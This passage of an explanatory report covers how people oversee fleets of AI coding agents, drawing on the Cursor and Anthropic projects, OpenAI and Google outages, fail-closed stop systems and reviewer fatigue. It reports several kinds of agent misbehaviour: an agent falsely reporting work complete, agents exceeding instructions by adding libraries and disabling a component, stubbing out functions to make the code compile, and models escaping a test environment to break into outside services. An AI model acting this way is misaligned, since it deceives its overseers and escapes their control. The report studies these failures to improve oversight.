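A hub makes it easy to record messages, because everything sent between workers and orchestrator passes through one place, where ordinary software can save a copy before the orchestrator reads it. At about 11 messages per task, storage costs almost nothing. Peers can have the same record if they send their messages through a shared service that keeps copies. In both designs, the log stays intact even if an orchestrator or agent crashes, misreads a report or leaves something out.

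Someone still has to read the log. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers with access to the unused evidence would have covered many of the failures they studied, but did not test this. Such a reviewer should preferably run on a different model from the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses, and that agents tend to reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. A second copy of the orchestrator's model might well accept the same false comment about the bug.

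Even a complete message log omits whatever the agents do not mention. The renamed account would appear only in the records of the chat system where the agent renamed it.

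## Two fleets of coding agents: Cursor and Anthropic

Coding agents are easier to check than agents that work through a chat system, because most of what they produce ends up in a repository, which keeps every version of a project's files. Most programmers manage repositories with Git, a program that records each set of changes as a commit. An agent edits its own copy of the files, merges in other agents' changes and pushes the result to the shared repository.

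In early 2026, two companies described fleets that built large programs this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, moved from equal agents to a hierarchy of planners and workers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used no orchestrator.

### Cursor: from a shared file to planners

Cursor's engineers wanted agents to build a web browser from scratch. At first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. If the lock worked like a dispatcher that serves one agent at a time, the saturation formula implies that each agent held it for a third to a half of its working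 cycle.

Agents often kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that further prompting did not help.

The engineers then replaced the lock with a simpler rule under which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

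In the next design, a planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to start another. Each round lasted until its slowest worker finished. To fix this, the engineers combined the planner with the executor and dropped the judge. The combined agent had nine jobs, from research to merging code, and did them badly. It paused at random, wrote code itself, and reported that the work was complete when it was not.

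In the final design, a root planner divides the goal into tasks and can create subplanners for parts of it, which can create subplanners of their own. Workers pick up the tasks and have no contact with each other. When a worker finishes, it reports what it did and any concerns, and the surrounding software delivers the report to the planner that requested the task. Until then, the planner has no information about which worker, if any, has the task. Planners therefore create all the tasks but cannot watch or stop the workers doing them.

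The engineers also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of every worker's changes and merged them. It quickly became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, and the engineers removed it because the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. The fleet peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each.

The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that roughly 2,000 agents ran at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The engineers divided the browser into several streams of work and ran each on its own machine, with about 300 agents and its own root planner, so the agents did not form a single hierarchy.

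### Anthropic: one lock file per task

In February 2026 Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code (here in the language C) into instructions for a processor. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the repository, and repeated three steps:

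1. The agent claims a task by adding a small text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to choose something else.
2. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, pushes the result and deletes the lock file.
3. The surrounding software starts a new session in a fresh container.

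The agents usually chose the next most obvious problem. Each session started without memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept progress notes in the repository. Carlini gave a few of them standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, but let the agents choose individual tasks.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. However, it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

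Dividing the work was easy while many tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents did not help. A lock on that bug would have prevented the duplicate fixes but left 15 agents waiting.

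Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further search. Carlini redistributed the work by changing the test, without assigning a task to any agent.

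### What the two accounts can establish

Locks failed at Cursor and worked at Anthropic, probably because of how much each lock covered. All of Cursor's agents needed the same lock, so one slow agent delayed all the others. In Carlini's design, each lock covered one task, so an agent that kept its lock for hours blocked only that task. But the two fleets also used different models and worked on different programs, and neither company tested these factors separately.

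*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested the effect of locks on 32 simple simulated agents, which were not language models. Without coordination, 78 per cent of completed tasks repeated a teammate's work. Locks alone reduced this only to 64 per cent, because a lock prevents two agents from doing a task at the same time but not from redoing a finished one. Adding a shared record of finished tasks eliminated the repetition and doubled the useful output. Carlini's agents had both, since the repository held the finished code as well as the locks.

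The companies' accounts show that fleets of this size can write large programs that partly work, and they describe failures that other operators should expect. But both companies sell coding agents, and neither gave a single agent the same task and budget as its fleet. Cursor's engineers also changed their prompts and instructions along with the design, and Lin thinks the prompts matter more than the models or the software that coordinates them.

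*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 60 randomly drawn programming projects. Letting a main agent delegate to as many as 20 subagents raised the share of hidden tests its program passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

Teams helped more on hard projects, but often because they checked their work more. On one hard project, a single agent passed 47 per cent of the tests and a team passed 77 per cent. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to examine the original program's behaviour before writing any code, it passed 75 per cent. Carlini's result may also be due as much to the tests and the comparison with GCC as to the number of agents. But the runs in Lyu and colleagues' study usually ended within four hours, so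 they are weak evidence about projects that take weeks.

### What a supervisor could see, refuse, stop and trace

| | Cursor's browser fleet | Anthropic's compiler team |
|---|---|---|
| See | A live list of tasks and commands, and a log of every message, action and output | A log of each session's output, plus the lock files and progress notes |
| Refuse | No central check on changes after the engineers removed the integrator | Automatic tests on new commits, added late in the project |
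| Stop | The whole run, with no way to redirect it | Each agent's loop or container |
| Trace | Replay of the full log | The repository's history and the session logs |

Cursor's log was the more detailed of the two. The engineers could replay a session from it and used AI to search it for patterns, such as many agents running the same Git command at once. A terminal screen summarised the current state for the operator. During one demonstration it listed 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress.

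Neither account describes a permission check on individual actions. Carlini ran Claude with an option that skips permission prompts, and relied on the containers and the lack of internet access to limit damage. Cursor's agents were supposed to write a browser from scratch, but they added outside libraries and, on their own initiative, disabled the browser's unfinished JavaScript engine. For a later run, the engineers listed forbidden libraries in the instructions. A project like this lists its libraries in a single file, so ordinary software could also have rejected any commit that added one without approval.

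Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended, so a supervisor had to stop the loop as well as the agent. One agent accidentally stopped its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it. Stopping a coding agent is safer than stopping one halfway through a payment, because the shared repository keeps the last accepted version and only unpushed work is lost.

The project's public repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, contains 3,982 commits, and anyone can see in its history which tasks the agents claimed. But Sarkar points out that a denied claim never becomes a commit, so an investigator could not tell from the history that an agent had spent hours competing for tasks. Only the session logs might contain that information.

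### The repository as an oversight chokepoint

In both fleets, every change had to pass through the repository to become part of the program. Like Omega's shared record, the repository gave operators one place to check them all, though it did not assign tasks. By default, Git only stops agents from overwriting changes they have not yet merged, so an operator who wants to reject bad changes has to add other checks.

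The two companies made opposite choices about those checks. Late in the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block such commits. Cursor's engineers first required every commit to be free of errors, but a single typo could then halt the fleet, because workers abandoned their tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. The engineers decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors, and suggested that an agent could regularly copy the code to a separate branch and clean it up before release.

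The effect was visible in Cursor's public repository. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) found that the automatic tests were failing and that Cursor's fleet had merged changes anyway. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. This is compatible with Lin's description, because when there is always a small error somewhere, no version compiles, even if each error lasts only a few commits. Willison got the browser to run a few days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, and described the result in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The browser displayed legible pages with some obvious faults.

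The tests had detected the errors, but code did not have to pass them to be merged. That was acceptable for an experimental browser that nobody depended on. But if new code goes live as soon as an agent commits it, a harmful change takes effect before any clean-up.

The test suite also influenced what the compiler team worked on, because agents looked for failing tests to fix. A supervisor could direct such a fleet by adding tests, without tracking which agent was free. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Even very good tests cover only what their author thought to check. A compiler that secretly inserted a password into every program it built could still pass a suite that checked only whether the programs gave the right results.

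### Larger fleets later in 2026

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a successor to the browser fleet that peaked at about 1,000 commits a second. Git's locks could not handle that rate, so Cursor built its own version control system. Every change passes through this system, and the engineers built some of the fleet's rules into it. For instance, if a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits to the file while another agent splits it up. When two agents' changes conflict, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict.

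Separate review agents check the work. Some see a worker's full record, while others see only its output or the finished code, and Lin found that no single view caught everything. If each commit took a minute to review, it would take 60,000 copies of a reviewer to keep up with the peak rate. At that rate, only simple software rules can check every change before it enters the repository.

Cursor compared the old and new fleets by giving each the same models and four hours to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The new fleet passed 73 to 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11 to 77 per cent.

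With the model Grok 4.5, the old fleet made 68,000 commits in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the engineers paused it. The new fleet made about a seventieth as many commits in the same time and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, so the number of commits is a poor measure of progress. This comparison is better evidence than the January accounts, but Cursor had changed the planning, version control and reviews together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

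Anthropic's larger project had more human involvement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude to translate Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Scripted workflows divided up the files and errors. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.

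Sixteen agents shared each working copy. Early on, some ran Git commands that discarded or hid the others' unfinished changes, so Sumner had Claude add a ban on such commands to the instructions. Separate copies may be more reliable than instructions. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested how well teams with a central manager could reproduce research papers. A team whose agents shared one workspace and were told not to interfere with each other scored 55.5, slightly below a single agent's 57.2, while a team with separate copies scored 63.3.

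Unlike Cursor's operators, Sumner could redirect the fleet during the work by having Claude edit the workflows. When agents got code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents worked on a separate branch, and Sumner merged it into the main version only after every test passed on all platforms and a manual check confirmed that the tests were running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed.

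## When the central service fails: OpenAI and Google Cloud

If the shared repository had gone offline during either coding project, the agents could have kept working on their own copies until it came back. Most programs are much less able to keep working when a central service they depend on fails. OpenAI and Google Cloud have each explained how a fault in a central service disrupted nearly everything around it. OpenAI's fault came from a monitoring tool and Google's from a permission check, and an overseer of AI agents would want both kinds of tool. Neither assigned any work, so separating oversight from assignment does not by itself remove the single point of failure.

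### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. In each cluster, a control plane directs the nodes that answer users' requests. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements. Engineers had installed it to monitor the control planes in more detail, as part of an effort to make OpenAI's systems more reliable.

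The program's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. If the work per request grows in proportion to the number of nodes, *n*, the total work grows with *n*². These requests would then put 10,000 times as much load on the API server in a 5,000-node cluster as in a 50-node test cluster, while Kubernetes' routine status updates would grow only a hundredfold.

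This helps explain why testing missed the problem. The engineers had tried the program on a test cluster without trouble. They had also checked how much processor time and memory it would need in every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the API servers. In most of the large clusters, thousands of nodes sent requests at once and the control plane failed.

Programs that were already running should have survived, as they do in Borg. But OpenAI's programs found each other through DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address, and DNS depended on the API server. Each node kept copies of recent DNS answers, so at first the programs could still make contact. As the copies expired over the next 20 minutes, programs could no longer find each other, and the nodes' new look-ups put more load on the control plane. The delay had also hidden the damage while the rollout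 spread to more clusters.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which triggers the rollout |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify the engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers see the first minor problems, and the engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin to move traffic away from the failing clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The disruption reaches its peak |
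| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:45 pm | ChatGPT is mostly working again |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

The engineers found the cause within three minutes of the first alerts, but no cluster recovered for another 80 minutes. To undo the change, they had to delete the telemetry service, but deletions go through the API server, which was too overloaded to respond.

To reduce the load, they simultaneously made the clusters smaller, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new resource-intensive requests, and gave the API servers more capacity. They eventually regained enough control to delete the program. Some clusters still needed manual repairs because many services tried to download what they needed at the same moment.

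### How monitoring can block intervention

OpenAI's outage is good evidence that monitoring can prevent intervention, but only under particular conditions. The telemetry service did harm because its requests took a lot of computing power to handle and went to the same servers that the engineers needed for repairs. If the nodes had sent their measurements to a separate system, an overload there would have left the engineers with less information but full control of the clusters.

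Suppose an API server can answer 1,000 requests a second and drops the rest at random. If monitoring programs send it 5,000 a second, an engineer's request gets through about one time in five, and a repair that takes ten steps needs about 50 attempts. If the server always answers engineers first, their few requests get through immediately and the monitoring programs still get almost as many answers as before.

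Kubernetes has a feature for ranking requests in this way. In ahmet.im's *OpenAI Kubernetes incident*, an engineer whose team also runs monitoring programs on every node describes giving requests from such programs lower priority than those from system administrators. The engineer did not know whether OpenAI used the feature or whether it would have prevented the overload. For a fleet of agents, the same principle would put stop orders ahead of status reports, because a late stop order lets an agent keep acting, while a late report usually does little harm.

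Ranking requests does not help if the server crashes, and a spare server may not help either. Another outage began on 10 April, when a control-plane service for one of OpenAI's ChatGPT clusters ran out of memory. Engineers moved the traffic to a healthy cluster and enlarged it to handle the load. The enlarged cluster sent more requests to its own control-plane service, which then failed too.

After the December outage, OpenAI promised an emergency route to the API servers that would work in any circumstances. It also planned to release infrastructure changes in stages while monitoring both the services and the control plane, to run tests that deliberately introduce faults, and to make its services less dependent on the control plane. The emergency route is the most relevant to oversight because it lets operators stop something when the usual controls fail. It also bypasses those controls,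 so an operator would have to restrict access to it and record each use in a separate system.

Separate control planes are useful only if the separation is complete. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty change in July 2025 to a control plane that mainly managed low-priority work. That control plane also managed some of the models that served customers, so the change degraded ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes.

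Monitoring AI agents can use far more computing power than measuring servers, because another model may have to read what the agents write. SiliconANGLE puts the overhead of a newer OpenAI monitoring system at about 20 per cent of the infrastructure allocated to the models it monitors. At that rate, a fleet running on 1,000 processors would need another 200 for monitoring. Reserving those 200 mainly costs money, but if the agents and the monitor share one pool, a burst of activity by the agents could slow the monitor when it has the most to check.

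### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies, whose programs use them by sending requests to Google's APIs. These requests must pass through a service called Service Control, which checks, for instance, that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Service Control is a central point of oversight, but it does not assign work.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report. Google ran Service Control separately in each region, with a separate database of policies, so that a failure in one region would not spread to others. But quotas had to be the same everywhere, so any policy change reached every region's database within seconds.

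The outage developed in four steps:

1. On 29 May, engineers added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and no such change happened during the release, so the gradual rollout did not test it.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone or something inserted a policy with blank fields into the databases. Within seconds, every region had a copy.
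3. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, in every region.
4. Without Service Control, customers' requests to many Google products returned errors.

Engineers began to investigate within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an emergency off switch, which they called the red button, but they needed about 25 minutes to get it ready and about 40 to apply it everywhere. The smaller regions then began to recover.

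In some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the database at once and overloaded it. The engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. In the us-central1 region, this took up to two hours and 40 minutes. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, the last product on Google's list, a service for running AI models, recovered at 6:18 pm, about seven and a half hours after the faulty policy arrived.

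Google's regional copies protected it against broken hardware but not against a bad instruction that all of them applied. Borg's independent cells limit the same risk. Similarly, if an operator sends a faulty rule to 12,000 AI agents at once, they may all stop, or all receive a permission they should not have. Sending each rule to 100 agents first would limit the damage, but it would also delay an urgent ban for the rest.

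BTW Media notes that most virtual machines and data streams already running continued to work. Customers mainly had trouble inspecting, changing or rescuing them. An operator's agents on those machines could have kept running while requests to shut them down returned errors. A check that fails closed should therefore refuse actions but let stop orders through. A stop order still needs proof of who sent it, but the machine running the agent could verify that from a signature without contacting the central service.

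Information about the outage also depended on the failed service. Google's public status page was down, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with the systems it monitored.

Google decided to split Service Control into separate functions that fail open, so that a request can go ahead if its check fails. In the report that Ventrata reprinted, Google also commits to copying policy changes in stages, keeping new features switched off until engineers enable them, and keeping monitoring and customer notices working when Google Cloud is down.

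### Control Room, which fails closed

OpenAI has chosen the opposite default for its research: if the central control system goes down, model output stops. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes this system, which tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

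This rule applies to all research workloads that involve OpenAI's most advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is extending it to other research, while its public services have separate emergency arrangements. The rule also applies when someone switches off Control Room or tampers with it. Disabling Control Room therefore stops the work, whereas disabling a check that fails open would leave a person or agent free to act. Control Room could still be a target for someone who wants to disrupt OpenAI's research.

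The 35 seconds start only after a decision to intervene. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports a case from September 2026 in which a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Control Room could have saved most of that time only if a person or an automatic rule had sent it the order to stop the run soon after the alert.

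A central stop system also controls only what passes through it, and models sometimes get out of the systems meant to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Failing closed is easier to accept in research because a short halt does limited harm. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident. Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August. An hour lost to a Control Room failure is small by comparison.

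Stopping one kind of research may not leave much hardware idle. In August 2026 OpenAI moved one class of models into more secure environments, and over the following week the processors allocated to that class fell by 59.2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. But a failure of Control Room would stop all frontier research at once, leaving less other work to run on the idle processors. More processors would sit idle as OpenAI extends the system to more of its research. The figures also measure only processor use and don't show how long the displaced experiments were delayed.

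### An hour's halt against an hour unchecked

An outage at a public service affects many more people. OpenAI's platform had 900 million weekly users by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). During the Google outage, Ventrata had trouble processing its customers' online orders and payments. GitLab, which hosts code repositories, recorded two hours and 56 minutes of severe disruption in its *Incident Review*. Both companies were disrupted because a check on Google's side could not return a result, even though nothing was wrong with their requests.

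To choose a default, an operator can compare the harm of stopping for an hour with the harm of an hour without the check. Let *H* be the harm of the halt, *r* the number of harmful actions that the check normally refuses in an hour, and *h* the average harm that each would do. Failing closed is better if

*r* × *h* > *H*.

The chance of an outage does not appear in the formula, because the outage happens under either default.

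The fleet of 1,000 agents that each act every six seconds takes 600,000 actions an hour. If one in 10,000 is a payment or a deletion, that makes 60 an hour. Suppose the check normally refuses one of these 60, which would have cost $50,000, and each agent does $20 worth of work an hour. Halting the whole fleet for an hour then costs $20,000.

The operator could also hold only the payments and deletions. If they come from 60 different agents at random times during the hour, each of those agents waits half an hour on average, which costs $600 in total.

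| What happens during the hour | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Every action goes ahead | $50,000 |
| Every action waits | $20,000 |
| Payments and deletions wait, and the rest go ahead | $600 |

The third option is far better if all the harmful actions are payments or deletions. If half of the expected harm came from actions that look ordinary, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong address, letting them through would cost $25,000 and bring the total to $25,600, more than the cost of stopping everything. With these figures, holding only payments and deletions is the best choice as long as less than about 39 per cent of the expected harm comes from other actions.

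Rare disasters can also change the answer. A one-in-10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage during the hour would add $100,000 to the expected harm of failing open. Nobody can estimate that probability precisely for a new and powerful model, but even if it is very small, the expected harm could outweigh an hour of lost research. This is probably the strongest argument for Control Room's default.

The formula also assumes that the choice of default does not affect how often the check fails. This is true of accidents such as Google's faulty policy, but an attacker has a reason to overload a check that fails open.

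Different checks within one service may need different defaults. BTW Media argues that Google could safely skip a low-risk quota check and settle the accounts later, but that skipping an authorisation check could cause a security incident worse than the outage. The table applies the comparison to these two checks and three others.

| Check that is unavailable | Harm of an hour's halt | Harm of an hour unchecked | Default |
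|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's quota | Customers' services fail | Some customers use too much, and the provider can charge them later | Open |
| Permission to read confidential files | Some work waits | Nobody can undo a leak | Closed |
| Approval of payments and deletions | Some payments are late | Money or data may be gone for good | Closed |
| Stop system for experimental models | Research is delayed | A model may keep running after an order to stop it | Closed |
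| Style check on urgent alerts to hospital staff | Patients may go without care | Some alerts have poor wording | Open |

The hospital example shows that stopping is not always the cautious choice. If stopping could injure someone, the operator needs either a backup for the check or people who can take over the work.

Service Control combined several kinds of check in one program, so a fault in the quota code also blocked requests that had nothing to do with the new quota rule. Google plans to separate these functions, which would let each have its own default for what happens when it fails. Google then wouldn't have to choose between blocking every request and checking none of them when one function failed.

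### Between open and closed

A service can sometimes keep using its last valid policy. When the blank fields arrived in June 2025, each region could have rejected the new policy and kept the old one, a safeguard that BTW Media recommends. This would have been almost harmless for quotas, since few customers' limits change in an hour, but keeping old permissions brings back the problem of stale approvals.

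An old policy also becomes less useful as conditions change. In June 2019, a maintenance error shut down part of the control plane for Google's network. The network kept running on its existing settings for several minutes, which was not long enough for engineers to fix the fault. It then withdrew routes between the affected locations and lost capacity, and the resulting congestion hampered the tools engineers needed to diagnose the problem.

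An operator can make such a grace period safer by limiting how long it lasts, as five-minute permits do, and what agents may do during it, as the $5 spending blocks do. If 1,000 agents each hold one unused block when the central counter fails, they can spend at most $5,000 in total before they have to stop.

### Restarting after a halt

Failing closed adds a risk that the hourly comparison leaves out: the work that piled up during the halt may all resume at once. On 4 March 2026, an automatic safeguard at OpenAI had paused some of its computer scheduling. Other systems kept adding changes to the queue, based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many copies of the company's models out of service. Customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes.

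Something similar could happen with payments in a fleet of agents. An agent might queue a payment during a halt while its owner pays the bill by hand. If the check approves the queued payment once service resumes, the supplier is paid twice. Each held action therefore needs a new check against the current state of the account, and an operator may want to cancel any held for more than a few minutes.

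The permission service also has to handle the requests that arrive when it restarts. Google's system lacked a standard protection called randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits a random time before trying again, with the range of possible waits growing after each failure. Suppose 12,000 agents have been waiting for a permission service that normally handles 2,000 checks a second. If they all send a request in the first second, the service receives six times its usual load and may fail again. If they spread their first requests randomly over a minute, about 200 arrive each second. Each agent resumes its normal rate of one check every six seconds once it gets an answer, so the load climbs back to 2,000 a second over that minute.

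## One person approving the actions of many agents

A permission service may handle 2,000 checks a second, but a person can properly consider perhaps one decision a minute. If many agents have to wait for the same supervisor, the supervisor is a central component with limited capacity, even without assigning any work.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots worked on this problem two decades ago. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work well without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. The number of robots that would fill all of the operator's time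 is called the fan-out, and it equals

1 + neglect time / interaction time.

This is the saturation formula from the first section, with a person as the dispatcher. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time by interaction time. If a robot keeps working while the operator instructs it, its activity time is the sum of its neglect and interaction times, so both formulas give the same number.

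If each agent runs for ten minutes between reviews and a review takes one minute, one person can supervise 1 + 10/1 = 11 agents while making 60 decisions an hour. If each agent asks for permission after every 30 seconds of work and an answer takes ten seconds, one person can supervise 1 + 30/10 = 4 agents while making 360 decisions an hour.

The orchestrator in the first section could keep 31 agents busy, but a single supervisor who has to review each one every ten minutes would limit the fleet to 11. Letting the agents choose their own tasks would not raise that limit.

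### Why the real number is lower

Requests bunch together, as they do for the dispatcher in the first section, so agents have to wait even below the limit. Suppose runs still average ten minutes and reviews one minute, but both vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). Queueing theory implies that each of 11 agents waits just over two minutes on average for a review to begin, although the supervisor is idle 16 per cent of the time. With six agents, the average wait is about 40 seconds and the supervisor is idle almost half the time.

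Whetten, Goodrich and Guo discuss a version of the formula by Cummings, who studies how people supervise drones. This version adds waiting time to interaction time, so one minute of waiting per cycle reduces the fan-out from 11 to 6. Robots wait because the operator is busy with another robot, or has lost track of the situation and doesn't notice that one needs help. In their simulations, Whetten and colleagues found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

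Reviews also take longer when the supervisor loses track of what each agent was doing. After ten other reviews, remembering may take 30 seconds, which alone would lower the limit from 11 agents to 7.

Later experiments confirmed that the usual formulas overestimate fan-out. One reason is that neglect time depends on both how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. A nervous supervisor who checks every three minutes can handle only four agents, even if each could safely run for ten minutes. An overconfident supervisor can handle more, but mistakes build up between checks.

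*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect times to predict how well teams of robots would perform, but the predictions relied on the assumption that the robots were independent in certain respects. Coding agents that edit the same files are not independent, so their supervisor must also handle conflicts between them.

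Because of these complications, it may be better to measure fan-out directly and use the formula to work out the review time. If agents run for ten minutes at a time and a supervisor can manage only five of them well, each review effectively takes two and a half minutes, including time to catch up. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four coding sessions open and checks on them as needed.

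### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

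A high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all commands, and a person who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. Users who approve 97 per cent would look stricter than the perfect reviewer. The same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they are willing to refuse. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't prove that they neglect the commands.

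A better test is to plant known dangerous actions and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor with four agents that ask every 30 seconds would reach 50 prompts in less than nine minutes.

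The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also published the results to support making automatic checks the default. The decline during a session is good evidence of fatigue, though people with more at stake might tire more slowly. A complete test would count how often reviewers refuse harmless actions, because someone who refused everything would catch every planted command.

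Such tests could make public reporting more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. The share of planted actions that reviewers catch would be much more informative than the share of all actions they approve.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5 per cent of turns to interrupting around 9 per cent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median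 turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted, and they may interrupt more partly because they attempt harder projects. Anthropic found that 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore show that users pay some attention, but they do not measure how many harmful actions users prevent.

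Interrupting an agent is also harder when one person oversees more of them. Someone watching one agent can react within seconds, but someone who divides their time equally among 11 sees each one for about five minutes an hour.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The test with planted commands supports that argument where approval prompts are frequent, but it is not evidence against requiring approval for a few kinds of action, such as payments. Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from software development, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic expects that the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower or take another form in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

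### Ways to supervise more agents

The table compares the remedies by how many agents one person could supervise if the operator changed what reaches that person. In this example, each agent acts every six seconds and asks permission for one action in five. The calculation leaves out queues, so the real numbers would be lower.

| What reaches the person | Time between requests from one agent | Time per decision | Agents per person |
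|---|---|---|---|
| One action in five | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |
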